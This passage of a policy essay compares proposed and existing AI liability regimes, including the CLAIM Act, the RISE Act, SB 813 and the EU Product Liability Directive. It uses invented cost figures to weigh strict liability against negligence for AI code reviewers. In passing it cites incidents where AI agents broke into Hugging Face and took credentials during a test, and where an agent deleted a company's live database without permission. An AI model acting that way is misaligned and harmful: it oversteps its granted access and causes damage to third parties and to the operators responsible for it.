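Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Such a rule makes most sense for victims like Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. OpenAI could still dispute whether its agents had caused a particular loss, but it could not escape liability by proving that it had supervised them well.

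In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a narrower model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It would make developers strictly liable when their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an amount of computing that only the largest models reach. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own, a defense that California's AB 316 already bars in that state.

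Of the failures described so far, only the CrowdStrike outage, which grounded thousands of flights, might come close to those thresholds, and CrowdStrike's validator was not a large AI model. The bill exempts deployers, companies that build other developers' models into their products, and makers of tools, so it would not cover the retailer or most review vendors. It leaves existing claims in place, so for an ordinary leak, the quality of the AI reviewer would matter as much as it does now.

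The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. This argument has some merit, although courts can order a company to hand over its records, and OpenAI published much about its own failure without being ordered to. The argument is weaker for a retailer, whose records are easier to understand than the training of a large model.

A proposal from the Institute for Law & AI would also make some deployers strictly liable. It covers attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is partly meant to stop developers from escaping liability by blaming the criminal who misused the model.

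### Protection for approved conduct

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over their AI's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, used the AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documentation about the model, including its known limitations. According to NBC News, the protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The text published by the U.S. Senate also would not block state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside professional use.

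Under the RISE Act, a developer would earn protection by disclosing how often its reviewer fails, even if it did nothing to reduce the failures. The professional would remain responsible for relying on the reviewer. If the act had covered the briefs in *Noland*, it might have protected the companies whose tools missed the fabricated quotations, but it would not have protected the lawyer. The act would probably not protect a vendor that sells code review to a retailer either, because programmers are unlikely to count as learned professionals.

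The version of California's SB 813 that attracted attention in 2025 took a different approach. Private bodies approved by the state would certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model would get a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. Disputes about a reviewer's quality would then mostly take place at certification, before anyone had been hurt, which would make the outcome more predictable for developers. But a certificate is only as good as the tests behind it, and it may not cover how a deployer sets up the product. Trustwave's clean reports on Heartland illustrate the risk of relying on certificates. Existing state safe harbors, such as Ohio's, at least depend on the security program of the company that had the breach.

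| Proposal | Status | Who would be liable | Harm covered | Would a good AI reviewer help the defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Injury, property damage, financial loss and distress | Yes against claims of carelessness, only indirectly against strict liability |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Developers and operators | Damage or loss from hacking | Yes, as a reasonable safeguard |
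| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Developers | Harm to third parties | No |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Model law, July 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Catastrophes only | No |
| RISE Act | Senate bill, June 2025 | Developers lose protection if reckless | Errors in professional services | Disclosure matters more |
| SB 813 | California bill, 2025 version | Developers, with a defense if certified | Injury and property damage | Mainly at certification |

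### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already adopted a law under which reasonable care is no defense. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which does not bind Britain, will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI.

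An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not consider the manufacturer's effort, so an AI reviewer could help the manufacturer only by preventing the defect. Even if the reviewer had checked every line of code and engineers had read the code as well, the manufacturer would still be liable if the product was unsafe and hurt someone.

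The closest thing to a reasonable-care defense covers only defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and countries may choose not to allow it. Showing that a reasonable company would have missed the defect is not enough. The defense would not cover a missing ownership check, because a simple automated test can find one.

Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, when deciding whether a product was defective. A manufacturer remains responsible for software updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. If a hacker exploits a flaw and somebody is hurt, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the hacker.

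The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely, unless the manufacturer can prove otherwise. A vendor with good records of its AI reviewer's verdicts would be much better placed to rebut these presumptions than one that had deleted them.

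But the list of harms is short: death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Only people can claim, not companies. PocketOS would therefore get nothing for its deleted database, but a family with no backup might be compensated if an agent erased its photographs.

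Pure financial loss and invasions of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive, so the shopper whose order history leaked would still rely on the GDPR. She might have a claim under the directive if a violent former partner used the leak to find her and injured her. The retailer could count as the manufacturer of its own website, because the directive includes companies that develop products for their own use, but whether an online shop is a product would be disputed.

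Like the AI LEAD Act's strict liability claim, the directive offers little to victims of a model that its developer was still testing. The European Commission made a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier by requiring companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and by letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. Proof of careful review would still have been useful under it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after this year's incidents, including from Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament.

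### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that nothing would make AI safer than holding its creators "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc quotes him. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, takes the same view, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

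Bessent's words, taken literally, describe strict liability, which existing American law mostly does not impose on AI developers. Courts also have not settled whether AI models count as products, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) complains in the summary of its other model bill, on product liability. Trahan's draft would be more useful than current law for making creators pay for whatever they build.

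Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, sees a gap here. In his view, an agent might do something that would be criminal for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This could happen because the hacking statute requires intent and a negligence claim fails if the company was careful. But it need not be common. OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the Hugging Face breach would give a claimant plenty of evidence for an ordinary negligence case.

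Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, takes a position between the two. According to Roll Call, he told a Senate hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to cover new situations, but he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability. LaCasse reports that Ohm wants strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident, and would apply it to deployers as well as developers. A leak like the retailer's would stay under negligence, which seems sensible if the aim is to protect people from the worst harm first.

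Some defenders of the common law also want to codify it. The model statute in Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) is meant to "clarify and reinforce" the common law and prevent a patchwork of state AI rules for three years. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), would leave common-law and product liability claims in place and add audits and incident reports for large developers.

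### Letting a jury decide on the malfunction alone

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would change negligence law instead of replacing it. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that some cases should reach a jury without any further evidence that the developer was careless. This would apply when the model behaved much as a person does when committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or when it clearly fell short of the safety that people could legitimately expect.

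The Hugging Face intrusion is a nearly perfect example, because the agents broke in and took credentials. Hugging Face could get its case to a jury without an expert identifying what OpenAI should have done differently. OpenAI could still win by showing the jury how it had supervised the agents. This is the important difference from strict liability, and it gives developers a good reason to run a reviewer and keep its records.

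The retailer's customer would gain less. Overlooking a missing check does not resemble a crime, and the AI reviewer's vendor has probably warned buyers that it makes mistakes. The customer would have a better argument if the vendor had advertised near-perfect detection of that exact flaw.

Ramakrishnan would also widen the duty of care to cover financial and emotional harm from this kind of behavior. This change might help the car rental firms that lost only money when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, since a person who deleted a company's live data without permission could well be committing a crime.

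### Would strict liability improve review?

Sen. Durbin, who supports the AI LEAD Act, said it would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators made a similar argument about rogue agents.

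In theory, strict liability should not change how much review a company does. On the invented figures used earlier, human review of the 500 changes that touch customer data costs the retailer $50,000 a year and prevents $450,000 of harm. If every injured customer sued and won whatever the law allowed, this review would save the retailer up to $450,000 in damages under either negligence or strict liability, so it would pay for the review. It would not spend $950,000 on reviewing the other 9,500 changes under either rule, because that would prevent only $50,000 of harm. Strict liability would mainly change who pays for the harm that remains after sensible precautions.

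But most injured customers do not sue, and many who do cannot prove what the company did wrong. If customers recovered only a tenth of their losses, the same human review would save the retailer $45,000 in damages. That is less than the review costs, so a retailer that cared only about money would skip it. If strict liability raised the share to half, the review would save $225,000, several times its cost. So strict liability can improve review, but only by making good claims easier to win. It would not help customers who cannot prove a loss or whose terms of sale rule out a class action.

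Strict liability might also make companies more willing to test their reviewers. In a negligence case, a bad test result can prove that the company knew of the danger. A strictly liable company pays whether or not it knew, so it has less to fear from that result and more to gain from fixing the problem. Ramakrishnan, however, warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Both effects are plausible, since even a strictly liable company may not want to give victims proof that its product caused their losses, or evidence for punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits need support from regulation that checks developers before anyone is harmed.

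Who has to pay may matter more than whether liability is strict. The retailer decides whether people read the riskiest changes and can add an ownership test in a few days. The developer of its coding agent can do neither. A law that made only the developer pay would give the retailer less reason to take those precautions, unless the shopper could still sue the retailer for negligence. Both the AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill would allow such a suit.

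### Would it deter useful agents?

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Several Republicans at his hearing stressed the need to compete with China, according to Roll Call.

Under the invented figures, about $440,000 of expected harm remains each year if the retailer has people review the 500 riskiest changes and adds a second AI reviewer. Strict liability would make the retailer pay for that harm, which comes to about $720 for each sensitive change (one that touches customer data) and about $8 for each other change. The retailer would stop making sensitive changes worth less than $720 to it after the cost of review, and would continue with nearly all its other changes.

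Giving up those changes would be no great loss if they cost customers more than they earned, but it would be if their benefits went mostly to other people, because the retailer would pay for all of the harm while collecting only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason. Vaccines also protect people who never buy them. In the mid-1980s lawsuits drove several American vaccine manufacturers out of the market, and in 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate injured people without proof of fault. The developer of an agent that finds security flaws in free software is in much the same position, since it earns nothing from most of the people the agent protects.

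A rule that applied only to AI could also push companies to use human programmers even where they are no safer. If programmers make as many dangerous mistakes as the agent, but the retailer pays for the programmers' mistakes only when the retailer was careless, it has a reason to prefer the programmers.

The risk is greatest for AI reviewers. In the retailer's example, a $50,000 reviewer prevents $4 million of harm and misses $1 million. A vendor that had to pay for every miss would need to charge more than $1 million a year. The retailer would still buy the reviewer at that price if it otherwise had to pay for the full $5 million of harm, but if most of its customers never sued, it would go without one. The AI LEAD Act partly avoids this problem by requiring a defect for liability, since a working reviewer can miss a flaw without being defective. A stricter law would do better to make the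 companies that create and release a dangerous change pay for the harm, and hold the vendor liable only for carelessness and broken promises.
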